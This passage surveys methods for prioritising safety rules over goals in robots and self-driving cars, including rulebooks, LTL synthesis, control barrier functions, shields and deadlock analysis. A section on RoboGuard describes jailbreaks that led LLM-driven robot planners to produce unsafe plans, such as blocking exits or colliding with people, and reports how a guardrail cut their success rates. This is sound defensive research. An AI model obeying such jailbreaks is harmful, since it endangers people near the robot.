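Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, let the designer measure each violation in whatever way suits that rule. They developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. A rule is a function r that assigns every possible outcome a number, with 0 for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, not just the car's.

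For a speed limit, r could be the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking as hard as possible then still lowers r when a car can't avoid hitting somebody. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car has to choose the least bad option even when all of them are terrible.

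A rulebook is a set of such rules with a priority order, which may be partial, so two rules can remain unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Wherever x does worse than y on a rule, x must do better than y on a more important one. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, this is the lexicographic ordering again.

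Censi and colleagues illustrate the partial case with four ways to deal with an obstacle in the lane.

| Option | Blocked by the obstacle? | Crosses the lane boundary? | Too close to the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past in the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: swing out | No | Yes | No |
| d: swing out further | No | Yes | No |

Not being blocked ranks highest, and a short path ranks lowest. The lane rule and the distance rule rank between them, but neither outranks the other. Option a is worse than all the others because it leaves the car blocked. Option c beats d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Neither b nor c beats the other, since b is worse on distance and c is worse on the lane, so a manufacturer may choose either. If a regulator later ranks the lane rule above the distance rule, b becomes the best option, and if it ranks the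 distance rule higher, c does.

This rulebook lists stopping, unlike the 2020 planner. But it too ranks a goal, getting past the obstacle, above two safety properties.

Partial orders let designers build a rulebook in stages. A base rulebook could contain rules that hold everywhere, and each country could add its own. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never reverse an existing preference between outcomes: ranking two rules that had no ranking between them, combining equally ranked rules into one (for example, as a weighted sum), and adding a new rule below all the others. Inserting a new rule higher up can reverse preferences, so a country that adds a high-ranking rule has to check its effects on the rest of the rulebook.

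### Who is at fault, and how many rules there are

In one of the planning experiments for the rulebooks, the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) ≈ 12.9 metres to stop, and it can't avoid a collision.

The measure of violation is the car's speed at impact. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane and hits the vehicle there, because the longer path gives it more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then divide the rule in two and rank collisions that are the car's own fault above those caused by others. Now the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving against the traffic. Even if it brakes immediately, the car is still travelling at roughly 4 metres per second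 at impact.

Under the second rulebook, the car therefore takes a path with a faster impact to avoid being at fault. The choice between the two rankings is a legal and ethical one, and the formalism works the same way with either. In two further experiments, changing the order of the lane and distance rules, or the weights within a combined rule, changed the car's path as expected. All three experiments show planned paths in individual scenes and don't measure how often a car with a given rulebook would have an accident.

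nuTonomy's own software used rulebooks of about 15 rules for cars that drove themselves in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen groups, including rare rules such as not scaring farm animals. They rank human safety highest and comfort and progress lowest, and regard the order of everything in between as open to discussion. They think regulators, not engineers, should set the important priorities after a public debate, especially those about safety and liability.

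### Breaking a rule as seldom as possible

Single-trajectory planners treat the behaviour of their surroundings as known, at least until the next update, but a synthesised controller has to work whatever the environment does. In *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018) look for a controller that satisfies a hard LTL formula in every case and comes as close as possible to satisfying a set of soft ones. The soft formulas are all safety properties of the form G φ, while the hard formula may include liveness properties.

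In their example, a robot guides visitors through a museum. It must visit both exhibitions again and again, but the key to the second one is in the staff office, where the robot shouldn't disturb anybody. The hard formula contains GF exhibition₂, and G ¬office is soft. The robot has to enter the office once, but once is much better than every day. To express this, Dimitrova and colleagues distinguish four levels for a soft rule G φ:

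| Level | Formula the controller guarantees | Meaning for the office |
|---|---|---|
| Full | G φ | The robot never enters |
| From some point on | FG φ | It enters, but eventually stops entering for good |
| Again and again | GF φ | It keeps entering, but also keeps out infinitely often |
| None | None of these | It may end up in the office for good |

The levels don't measure how long a violation lasts. A robot that blocks the office for a year and then leaves forever satisfies FG ¬office, just like one that picks up the key and leaves.

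With several soft rules, the controller may have to divide violations among them. Suppose the robot can get from one exhibition to the other through a narrow passage or through the library, but it shouldn't enter an occupied passage or take visitors through the library. Suppose also that the passage is always occupied, and that each position in the trace stands for one trip between the exhibitions. (If a position stood for one second, a robot could satisfy GF ¬library by spending some time elsewhere.) A robot that alternates between the two routes satisfies each rule again and again. A robot that always uses the library always satisfies the passage rule but never the library rule.

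Dimitrova and colleagues' standard ordering ranks the alternating robot higher because it first counts how many rules reach at least the "again and again" level. Counting fully satisfied rules first would give the opposite result. They say the better choice depends on the application. If the two rules protected two people from injury, alternating would injure both.

### Results in the museum and the power network

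The method converts the problem into a set of logical clauses, some mandatory and some weighted, and passes them to a solver that maximises the total weight. With three soft rules, as in the museum, each rule earns 13 points if it always holds, 12 if it holds from some point on, 9 if it holds again and again, and 0 otherwise, for a maximum total of 39.

The designer also has to limit the number of states in the controller. With up to six states, no controller satisfied the hard formula. With eight, the solver took about 48 minutes to find one that scored 25. This robot enters the office once (12 points), never goes through the library (13 points) and always takes the passage (0 points). With ten states, the solver found a robot that alternates between the routes and scores 12 + 9 + 9 = 30. Dimitrova and colleagues state that this is the optimum, although the solver reached its two-hour time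 limit before finishing.

They also tested the method on power networks, where generators can fail and there may not be enough electricity for everybody. Critical consumers must always have power, and the others should have it when possible. In the largest network, with eight consumers and 23 soft rules, the solver found a two-state controller in under a second, but it ran out of time with six states. Computing time therefore limits the method to small controllers.

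*Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) extends the method so that any LTL formula can be a soft requirement and soft requirements can have priorities. One advantage over a weighted average is that the result is an LTL formula, so the museum's staff can read "the robot eventually stops entering the office" and decide whether to accept it.

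However, the worst case can make the levels useless. If we apply the 2018 method to the mine pump, with the methane rule as hard and the water rule as soft, the worst case is that the water stays high and methane stays in the air forever. The pump must then stay off forever, so no controller can guarantee the water rule even at the "again and again" level. Every controller that obeys the methane rule gets the lowest value, even one that never pumps. The rule with the built-in exception avoids this problem because the controller can guarantee it fully.

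### The smallest violation may not be the safest

Wu and Lyu's 2026 method first finds the smallest total violation that makes the car's problem solvable, then looks for a better trade-off within a slightly larger limit. One of their two simulations shows why the second stage matters. The car is waiting at a red light behind two other vehicles when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. The car isn't supposed to use the emergency lane, and a cyclist is coming the other way.

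With the first stage alone, the car turns slightly to the right and enters the emergency lane as little as possible. This keeps the total violation small but does little to get the car out of danger. With the second stage added, the car accelerates and steers further into the emergency lane. It breaks the traffic rule by more than the minimum, but it keeps the required distance from the other vehicle and the cyclist, fully or almost fully, until it has to come closer.

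In the other simulation, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car while an ambulance is close behind it. The only hard rule is to stay on the drivable part of the road. Keeping two metres from the pedestrian or the ambulance is negotiable, and so is reaching the far side of the junction. Wu and Lyu compare four trajectories. In three of them, the car swerves left while accelerating, swerves right without braking, or brakes sharply in the pedestrian's path. In the fourth, it turns left gradually while braking smoothly, and no other trajectory beats this one on every measure of risk.

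Several candidates can meet that standard, so the car still needs a way to choose between them. In the simulations, it picks the one closest to what its normal controller would have done, a criterion with no direct connection to who might get hurt.

The method's measure of severity grows with the mass of what the car hits, which can outweigh a pedestrian's greater vulnerability. In the simulation, the pedestrian weighs 70 kilograms and the ambulance 5,000, so an equally likely collision at the same relative speed counts nearly six times as much for the ambulance. The method treats the two risks as separate objectives, so this ratio doesn't decide the outcome by itself, but anyone who added the risks together would protect the ambulance first. Wu and Lyu show individual trajectories and no statistics over many runs, so it is unclear how often the second stage improves on the first.

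### Which hard rules can never conflict

Some sets of hard rules need no ranking. Suppose every rule prohibits one of the system's own actions under some condition:

G (Cᵢ ⇒ X ¬Aᵢ)

Halting then satisfies every rule, as waiting does for the delivery robot, provided the system can always halt and halting involves none of the actions Aᵢ. The designer can add any number of such rules without creating a contradiction. But duties to act can conflict with prohibitions, as "Pump when the water is high" does with a ban on pumping, and with each other, if the system can't perform both actions together.

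The wording of a rule doesn't show whether it is a prohibition or a duty. "Never leave the pump off when the water is high" is worded as a prohibition, but it forbids halting, so it is a duty to pump. A designer can test a rule by asking whether halting would satisfy it in every state the system might be in.

Applied to the examples, this test shows that some apparent conflicts between safety rules have a different cause.

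| Situation | Does halting satisfy all the safety rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High water and methane in the mine | No | With the pump off, the water rule fails |
| A van parked beside a solid line | Yes, if the car stops far enough away | It keeps its distance and stays in its lane |
| The key in the museum office | Yes | A robot that waits at the entrance doesn't enter the office |
| Vehicles appearing 12 metres ahead | No | The car needs 12.9 metres to stop |
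| A pedestrian in front and an ambulance behind | No | The ambulance may hit the car if it stops |

Putting safety before liveness would settle the cases of the car and the museum robot, because both could obey all their safety rules by giving up their goals. The car would stay behind the van, and the visitors would go without a second exhibition. The two planners break a safety rule because their designers ranked the goal higher. In the other three situations, giving up the goal isn't enough, so the designer has to rank the safety rules against one another.

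For the mine, the simplest way to avoid a contradiction is to keep the ban on pumping as a hard rule and make the duty to pump a soft one. The pump then always has a permitted action, but the mine may flood. If miners are trapped below and the sensor has detected only a trace of methane, this could be the wrong choice.

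## How is the ordering enforced while a robot runs?

A planner can put safety first when it chooses a route, but a robot's motors receive new commands many times a second, and any of them can break a safety rule. If somebody steps out of an office in front of the delivery robot, it has to brake at once, but the office planner of Lahijanian and colleagues took several seconds to find a new route. Engineers therefore also build the ordering into the component that picks or checks the next command.

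### Staying in a set and converging to a goal

Control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems, describes a robot by its state x, which lists quantities such as position and speed, and its input u, such as the force on the wheels. A common model is

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the change that happens without any input, and g(x) determines how strongly the input acts.

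In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) apply Lamport's distinction to this setting. They treat safety as invariance, meaning that a state that starts in a chosen safe set never leaves it, and liveness as asymptotic stability, which includes convergence to a goal. Both fit the formal definitions, because a run that leaves the safe set does so at some finite time, and the state can still converge after any finite run, however far from the goal that run ends. Control theorists had long paid much more attention to convergence than to invariance, and Ames and colleagues wanted to correct this.

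Invariance and convergence cover less than the general notions of safety and liveness. The rule "after the kitchen, go straight to the meeting room" restricts a step and not a state, so it becomes an invariant only if the state also records which room the robot was in last. GF delivered, which requires deliveries to keep happening forever, isn't a convergence goal because the robot has to leave each desk to make the next delivery. The robot therefore needs a new goal after every parcel.

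### A speed limit that shrinks near the edge

A designer describes the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a robot that drives along a line towards a wall at x = 1, a natural choice is h = 1 − x, its distance from the wall.

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that the state stays in the safe set exactly when h never decreases at the edge, so ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. (This requires that h has a nonzero slope there.) The condition leaves the robot free to approach at full speed until the last moment, and controllers that act only at the edge can switch their commands abruptly back and forth there. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict, since the robot could then never move closer to the wall. A control barrier function (CBF) uses a condition between these two:

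ḣ ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant, though any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 will also do. The robot may approach the edge at a speed proportional to the distance left. To see that it never gets there, differentiate h multiplied by e^(αt):

d/dt (e^(αt) h) = e^(αt) (ḣ + αh) ≥ 0

So e^(αt) h never falls below its starting value h(0), which means that

h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

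If h is positive at the start, it stays positive.

By the chain rule, ḣ equals the gradient of h times f(x) + g(x)u. Once the robot has measured its state, the barrier condition is therefore a linear inequality in u, and the allowed commands are those that satisfy it. The function h is a CBF only if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality.

A control Lyapunov function (CLF) does the same job for the goal. It is a function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and its condition is

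V̇ ≤ −γV

with a positive constant γ. The argument above, with the inequality reversed, gives V(t) ≤ V(0) e^(−γt), so V shrinks towards zero and the robot converges to the goal.

### Slack for the goal only

The two conditions can demand incompatible commands. A method from 2014 built a single control law that satisfied both, and it produced no law at all when they conflicted. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, instead let the goal condition give way. At every moment, their controller solves a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints. In its simplest form the program is to minimise

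u² + pδ²

subject to

V̇ ≤ −γV + δ

ḣ ≥ −αh

The slack variable δ is the amount by which the robot misses the goal condition, and p sets the penalty for missing it. The barrier condition has no slack, so the robot must satisfy it however large the penalty for missing the goal. These programs are small enough to solve on board. According to Ames and colleagues, walking robots and scale-model cars have run them 200 to 1,000 times a second.

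The wall makes a good test. Let u be the robot's velocity, so ẋ = u, and put the goal at x = 2, on the far side of the wall. Take V = (x − 2)² and set α, γ and p to 1. Then ḣ = −u and V̇ = 2(x − 2)u, and the two constraints become

2(x − 2)u ≤ −(x − 2)² + δ

u ≤ 1 − x

At x = 0.5, the goal condition is −3u ≤ −2.25 + δ, or δ ≥ 2.25 − 3u. Without slack, the robot would need a velocity of at least 0.75, but the barrier condition allows at most 0.5, so a program that treated both conditions as hard would have no solution. With slack, the optimal velocity would be 0.675 if there were no wall. The barrier condition limits it to 0.5, and the slack is 2.25 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.75.

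| Position x | Highest velocity the barrier allows | Best velocity without the barrier | Chosen u | Slack δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 (at the wall) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

From x = 0.5 on, the robot drives at the highest velocity the barrier allows, so the distance to the wall is 0.5 e^(−t). The distance is 0.07 after two seconds and 0.009 after four, and it never reaches zero.

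Raising p doesn't change what happens at the wall. Even if a unit of slack costs a hundred times as much, u must be 0 there. The outcome is different if the designer gives the barrier condition a slack variable ε as well, at a high price W. At the wall, the program then minimises u² + (1 − 2u)² + Wu², which gives

u = 2 / (5 + W)

This is positive for every finite W. With W = 100, the robot still drives into the wall at a velocity of 0.019. A penalty for safety violations thus has the same weakness here as it had for the undelivered parcels.

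In the first row of the table, the two conditions don't conflict, because a velocity of exactly 1 satisfies both. The program still returns 0.94, because a little slack adds less to the objective than the extra speed would. With p = 100 the velocity rises to 0.999. The program therefore puts safety above the goal but gives up some progress toward the goal to reduce effort, so the designer has to set p high enough for the robot to make normal progress when nothing is in its way.

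The controller also doesn't plan ahead. The robot at the wall had no way to reach its goal, but in two dimensions the same program can leave a robot deadlocked behind an obstacle it could have driven around.

### Adaptive cruise control

Ordinary cruise control holds the speed the driver has set. Adaptive cruise control also slows the car behind a slower one, so its goal of holding the set speed must sometimes give way to a safety rule. Ames and colleagues used it as their main example in 2016.

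The soft requirement is a speed of 22 metres per second (79 km/h), with V = (v − 22)². The hard requirement is to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. It comes from a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be at least half the number on the speedometer. (Half the speed in km/h is 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8 times the speed in metres per second.) If D is the distance to the car in front,

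h = D − 1.8v

In the simulations, the car starts at 18 metres per second, 150 metres behind a car travelling at 10. It speeds up to 22 metres per second while there is room, then slows to the speed of the car ahead. Throughout the run, h stays positive.

However, the controller in this first simulation accelerated and braked harder than is comfortable, because nothing in the program limited the force on the wheels. Adding a limit alone can leave the program with no allowed command that satisfies the barrier condition. This happens, for example, if the car is doing 22 metres per second behind one that keeps to a steady 10, and the distance has shrunk to the minimum of 39.6 metres. The gap closes by 12 metres every second, so the car must brake at 12 / 1.8 = 6.7 m/s², or 0.68 g, to stop h from falling. A comfort limit of 0.25 g doesn't allow that. To stay within the limit, the car would have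 had to start braking at about 51 metres.

Ames and colleagues therefore derived new barrier functions that include the distance the car needs to brake gently. With acceleration and braking both limited to 0.25 g, the simulated car took longer to reach the set speed and braked earlier, but it kept the required distance and stayed within the limit. They also compared an exact version of the new function with a simpler, more cautious one, which made the car stay further behind.

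Both versions assume a limit on how hard the car in front can brake. If that car brakes harder, the following car can end up in a state where no permitted force keeps the distance. A designer would then probably want the car to give up comfort, but in this program comfort is a hard requirement too. All these runs start from the same speeds and distance, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how it performs in traffic.

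A second example in the paper is lane keeping. A car travelling at 27.7 metres per second on a curved road must stay within 0.9 metres of the middle of its lane and may not accelerate sideways at more than 0.3 g. Its barrier function is the car's distance from the 0.9-metre limit minus the distance it needs to stop drifting. The soft requirement is to follow the commands of an ordinary steering controller. In simulation, the car met both hard requirements.

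Engineers can use a barrier in this way with any existing controller. If k(x) is the command that the controller would give, the program minimises

(u − k(x))²

subject to ḣ ≥ −αh. As long as k(x) satisfies the barrier condition, the robot carries it out unchanged. Otherwise the robot carries out the closest command that does.

### What the guarantee needs

The proof that h stays positive assumes that some available command always satisfies the barrier condition. That depends on the robot's motors and brakes as well as on the map. For a robot whose input u is its acceleration, h = 1 − x isn't a usable barrier, because ḣ = −v doesn't contain u. If the robot reaches the wall at speed, no command can stop it in time.

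Ames and colleagues describe a general remedy in their 2019 review. The designer picks a fallback manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin that the robot would have from now on if it started the manoeuvre immediately. If the robot can brake at a rate a, this gives

h = 1 − x − v² / (2a)

as long as it is moving towards the wall. With a = 0.5, a robot at x = 0.5 with a velocity of 1 has h = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. It is half a unit from the wall and hasn't touched anything, but it has already left the set from which braking works. The steep ramp in the five-state game was such a place too.

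For simple robots, a designer can work out such a function on paper. Finding one generally requires simulating the manoeuvre from each state and computing how the result changes with every component of the state, which takes a lot of computation for robots with many joints. In 2016, Ames and colleagues called constructing barriers under limited inputs an open problem for general systems. Barriers that are each valid alone can also conflict, as they might for the car between a pedestrian and an ambulance.

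The guarantee also depends on the model ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) shows that if something outside the model pushes the robot, and the push is small enough, the robot stays within a larger set, h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the strength of the push. In the wall example, a slight slope might add 0.1 to the robot's velocity, so that ẋ = u + 0.1. The controller still picks u = 1 − x near the wall, so the robot comes to rest where 1 − x + 0.1 = 0, at x = 1.1, which is 0.1 past the limit.

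A sensing error has the same effect. If the sensor reports a position that is 0.1 too low, the controller picks u = 1 − (x − 0.1), and the robot again stops at x = 1.1. A designer who knows that such errors never exceed 0.1 can use h = 0.9 − x instead, which reduces the space the robot can use. No margin helps with a person the robot fails to detect, because no barrier function includes that person. Tumova and colleagues list perfect models of the robot and its environment among the assumptions that do not hold in practice.

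Barrier functions can make a robot return to the safe set after it leaves, whereas a formula such as G ¬collision gives it no reason to avoid a second collision after the first. At x = 1.1, the condition u ≤ 1 − x requires a velocity of −0.1 or less, so a robot past the line must back up. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical benefit in their review. The benefit applies to functions like h that have a value outside the safe set, but not to an older type that grows to infinity at the edge.

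### Shields for robots that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A delivery robot trained this way might learn that the steep ramp is the fastest route, but it might have to hit somebody before it learned that the ramp is dangerous. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, wanted the robot to satisfy its safety properties while it learns and afterwards. They adapted an idea from *Shield Synthesis* (2015), which attached shields to reactive systems such as hardware designs.

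In a self-driving car, the shield enforces the higher-ranked safety rules, such as never jumping a red light, and the learner works out how to arrive quickly while driving smoothly. The rules can be any safety properties that a designer can write in temporal logic. Some are invariants, such as "the tank never holds less than one litre", but rules can also cover how long something must last. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened.

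An algorithm computes the shield before the learning starts.

1. It translates the safety formula into an automaton that stays in its safe states as long as the run obeys the formula.
2. The designer supplies a rough model of the surroundings with finitely many states. The model may leave out most details, but it must allow everything that the real surroundings can do.
3. The algorithm combines the two into a safety game, which the system wins if it visits only safe states.
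4. It computes the winning region in the same way as for the five-state game.

While the robot runs, the shield lets an action through if it leads to a state in the winning region, and otherwise replaces it with one that does. Such an action always exists, because a state without one wouldn't be in the winning region. A robot that starts in the winning region therefore never leaves it.

For the delivery robot in the mail room, the winning region of the safety game is {mail room, desk, storeroom}.

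| Doorway | Moves the shield lets through | Moves the shield replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Stay, go to the desk, enter the storeroom | Drive onto the ramp |
| Occupied | Stay, enter the storeroom | Drive onto the ramp, drive into the doorway |

The shield blocks the ramp even when the doorway is clear. Alshiekh and colleagues give the similar example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before anything has gone wrong.

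The shield lets the robot enter the storeroom because the safety game does not include deliveries. Keeping the goals achievable as well requires a shield based on a different game.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. It can come before the learner and supply a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and correct its choice. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which builds shields for systems with real-time deadlines, requires both kinds to allow only safe outputs. It also requires that a shield that comes first list every safe output, and that one that comes afterwards intervene only if the system would otherwise endanger safety. In an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the shield replaces the learner's action with "turn right".

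Because the shield checks only actions, the learner can be a neural network that nobody understands in detail. The amount of computation needed to build the shield depends on the formula and the rough model, not on the size of the network. Human trainers also don't have to adjust the rewards to discourage dangerous actions, as they do in some other methods.

The guarantee depends on the rough model in the second step. If the model wrongly rules out somebody stepping into the doorway while the robot is on the ramp, the winning region includes the ramp and the shield lets the robot use it. If the model allows things that never happen, such as people appearing from nowhere, the shield blocks harmless moves, and in the extreme case no winning region remains.

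### Guardrails for robots that take orders in plain English

Shields and barrier functions both start from a rule already written in mathematical form. Some newer robots take orders in everyday language, such as "find me a place to sit", which a large language model turns into a list of actions. The relevant dangers depend on what is in the building, so the robot cannot turn "do not harm anyone" into a formula until it has found out where the people are.

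Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, present a system called RoboGuard that writes the formulas while the robot runs. The designer supplies general rules in plain English and a list of the robot's possible actions. As the robot explores, it builds a map of regions and objects, such as a construction area, a person or a hammer. A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step about what each rule means in this place, and writes formulas such as

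G ¬goto(construction_area_1)

The conjunction of all these formulas is φ_safe. The second model never reads the user's orders, so those orders can't make it leave out a rule.

RoboGuard then checks the first model's proposed plan. It translates φ_safe into an automaton and feeds the planned actions to it one by one. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot gets the plan unchanged. Otherwise, the algorithm returns φ_safe instead.

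Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows. They derive the method from the 2013 planner of Tůmová and colleagues, which uses all-or-nothing rewards. The method has only two formulas, "obey φ_safe" and "carry out the requested plan", and ranks the first higher. The best choice is therefore the whole plan if it is safe, and otherwise anything that obeys φ_safe. But completing only part of a plan earns no reward. If a user asks the robot to inspect a desk, a plant and then the construction area, and the construction area is forbidden, RoboGuard rejects all three inspections. A planner with the lexicographic ordering for undelivered parcels would keep the first two.

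To test the system, the researchers used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, both to plan and to write the formulas. The rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The researchers chose seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person, and worded each in ten ways. They ran these 70 orders in three types of simulated environment (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for a total of 210 trials per attack method. Some attacks used jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to do what it would normally refuse.

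| Order | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a fixed, misleading template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Jailbreak written by an attack program | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak by a program that learns whether RoboGuard rejected its plans | Not tested | 2.5% |
| Jailbreak by a program that also reads the map and the formulas | Not tested | 5.2% |

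The planner's own training stopped nearly all the plain requests but very few of the jailbreaks, so RoboGuard provided most of the protection against jailbreaks. In the office building, the share of unsafe plans was 4.3% with the step-by-step reasoning and 12.8% without it. In another experiment with other rules, including "do not obstruct first responders" for a disaster robot, only one unsafe plan got through.

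The researchers also tried 35 harmful orders on a real wheeled robot. Every jailbreak worked without RoboGuard and none worked with it. They attribute the better result than in simulation to being able to make the simulated scenes harder. Chance may also have played a part, because a guardrail that fails 2.3% of the time would still stop all 35 attempts about 44% of the time.

The robot completed all ten harmless tasks in the main experiment, both with and without RoboGuard. These were errands such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs, so the result provides little evidence about tasks that lead close to a person or a hazard, where an overcautious formula would interfere most with the robot's work.

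Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies φ_safe, whatever plan the first model proposes. All the failures therefore come from formulas that don't express what the designer meant. In some trials, for example, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can serve as a weapon. The map can also be wrong or incomplete. In one run on the real robot, a user ordered it to find a person and drive into them. There was nobody on the map yet, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found somebody, RoboGuard wrote the rule that stopped it.

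Not everything in φ_safe is a safety property. For rules against blocking a place, the instructions to the second model recommend formulas such as

G (goto(exit) ⇒ F ¬goto(exit))

This formula is equivalent to GF ¬goto(exit), a liveness property. A plan passes the check as long as its last action isn't driving to the exit. The formula doesn't limit how long the robot may stand there. To keep a fire exit clear, a designer would need to set a deadline for leaving or ban stopping there.

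## Why do robots that put safety first get stuck, and what restores progress?

Suppose the delivery robot has stopped in front of a pillar, and its goal is on the other side. It has plenty of room to drive around and nobody is in the way, but it stays where it is. The robot is deadlocked, meaning it satisfies all its hard requirements but makes no progress.

This differs from a real conflict, in which no strategy reaches the goal safely. A robot locked in the storeroom faces such a conflict, and somebody has to open the door or give up the deliveries. The robot at the pillar is still in the winning region, so a safe strategy for reaching the goal exists, but the controller fails to follow it. The safety rule should not be relaxed here, and the right remedy depends on why the controller stops.

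### A robot that stops behind a pillar

The controller of Ames and colleagues must satisfy its barrier condition but may miss its goal condition at a cost. To see how this can fail, let the robot move in a plane with velocity u. Put the goal at (0, 0) and a round pillar of radius 1 at (3, 0), and set all the constants to 1. Then

V = x² + y²

h = (x − 3)² + y² − 1

The robot starts at (6, 0) and drives straight towards the goal until it reaches the edge of the pillar at (4, 0). The barrier condition now rules out any velocity towards the pillar. Driving sideways is allowed, but it takes effort and, at that moment, brings the robot no closer to the goal. The optimal command is therefore u = 0, with a slack of 16.

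For a robot that moves only when its motors drive it, the controller stops at the edge of an obstacle wherever

pγV ∇V = λ ∇h for some λ ≥ 0

The gradient ∇V points in the direction V grows fastest, and ∇h points away from the obstacle. The robot stops if the obstacle is exactly in the direction it would otherwise drive. As at the wall, raising the penalty p doesn't help, because a larger λ then satisfies the same equation.

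A robot slightly to one side of (4, 0) doesn't stop. At an angle θ around the pillar's edge, V is 10 + 6 cos θ, which is largest at (4, 0), where θ = 0. Sliding along the edge in either direction lowers V, so a small push frees a robot stopped at that point.

Now suppose the goal is a charging dock, and the designer wants the robot to line up with it early. Weighting sideways errors more heavily, with V = x² + 9y², has this effect. But V at the edge of the pillar is now

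18 + 6 cos θ − 8 cos² θ

This is 16 at θ = 0 and rises to about 19.1 at 68 degrees on either side. The robot can't get around the pillar without V increasing, and the controller never lets V increase. If the robot is nudged sideways, it returns to (4, 0). Robots that start well off the line end up there too, because the new V pulls them onto the line before they reach the pillar.

Matheus Reis and co-authors showed in 2021 that programs of this kind can create such stable stopping points. In *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024), Reis and Aguiar note that these points can be arbitrarily close to unsafe states. A designer may then have to choose very wide safety margins, which leave the robot less room to work in.

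### Changing the measure of progress

The two cases in the example have the same obstacle and differ only in V. Reis and Aguiar call V and h compatible if the controller has no stable stopping point other than the goal. For the pillar, V = x² + ky² is compatible if k is less than 4. The robot could therefore use a small k until it passes the pillar, then return to k = 9 to line up with the dock.

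Their controller applies this principle by smoothly changing the shape of V in certain regions until V is compatible with the obstacles. They derive the conditions for quadratic V and h, which describe round or elliptical shapes, and for two classes of robot model: linear systems, and robots that stand still without input and can move in every direction.

Other remedies have different limits:

- The 2021 paper rotated V, which removes the stopping points for a single convex obstacle.
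- Another method transforms irregular obstacles into balls that move out of the robot's way, but the transformation can be difficult to compute.
- A third method perturbs the constraints to shake the robot loose. This works for some deadlocks, but it changes the barrier condition too, so a robot at the edge may leave the safe set.

A remedy for deadlock can weaken the controller's safety guarantee. The perturbation method restores progress partly in this way, whereas changing V leaves the barrier condition unchanged.

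### Two pillars make a trap

The 2024 analysis assumes that obstacles don't overlap, and suggests replacing overlapping ones with a single larger obstacle. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, drop this assumption. If the robot is at the edges of r obstacles at once, the condition for stopping becomes

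pγV ∇V = λ₁ ∇h₁ + … + λᵣ ∇hᵣ, with every λ ≥ 0

Return to the original measure, V = x² + y², which gave no stable stopping point behind a single pillar. Put two pillars of radius 1 at (3, 0.8) and (3, −0.8). They overlap and form a notch at (3.6, 0), facing the robot. There the gradients are

∇V = (7.2, 0)

∇h₁ = (1.2, −1.6)

∇h₂ = (1.2, 1.6)

Since ∇V = 3∇h₁ + 3∇h₂, the condition holds with both λ positive, and the robot stops. This point is stable because every permitted direction leads away from the goal. To get out, the robot would have to back up until its distance from the goal grew from 3.6 units to about 4.1. A path planner with a map would find that route easily, but the controller computes only the next instant's motion. Checking each obstacle separately would miss the trap, since neither pillar causes it alone.

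Reis and colleagues show that a safety filter, which makes the smallest safe change to another controller's command, has the same problem. It stops the robot wherever the original command points straight into an obstacle, or into the notch between two. They also derive a criterion for when these stopping points are stable, which lets designers look for them before the robot gets stuck.

The program can even stop a robot in open space. Suppose a robot on a line has its goal at x = 0, and a slope pushes it away from the goal at a speed of 0.1. The program weighs the effort of driving uphill against the penalty for missing the goal condition, which has weight p, and the robot comes to rest where 2px³ = 0.1. With p = 1, it stops 0.37 short of the goal, and with p = 100 it stops 0.08 short. Raising the penalty therefore brings the robot closer to the goal here, although it doesn't help at the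 pillar.

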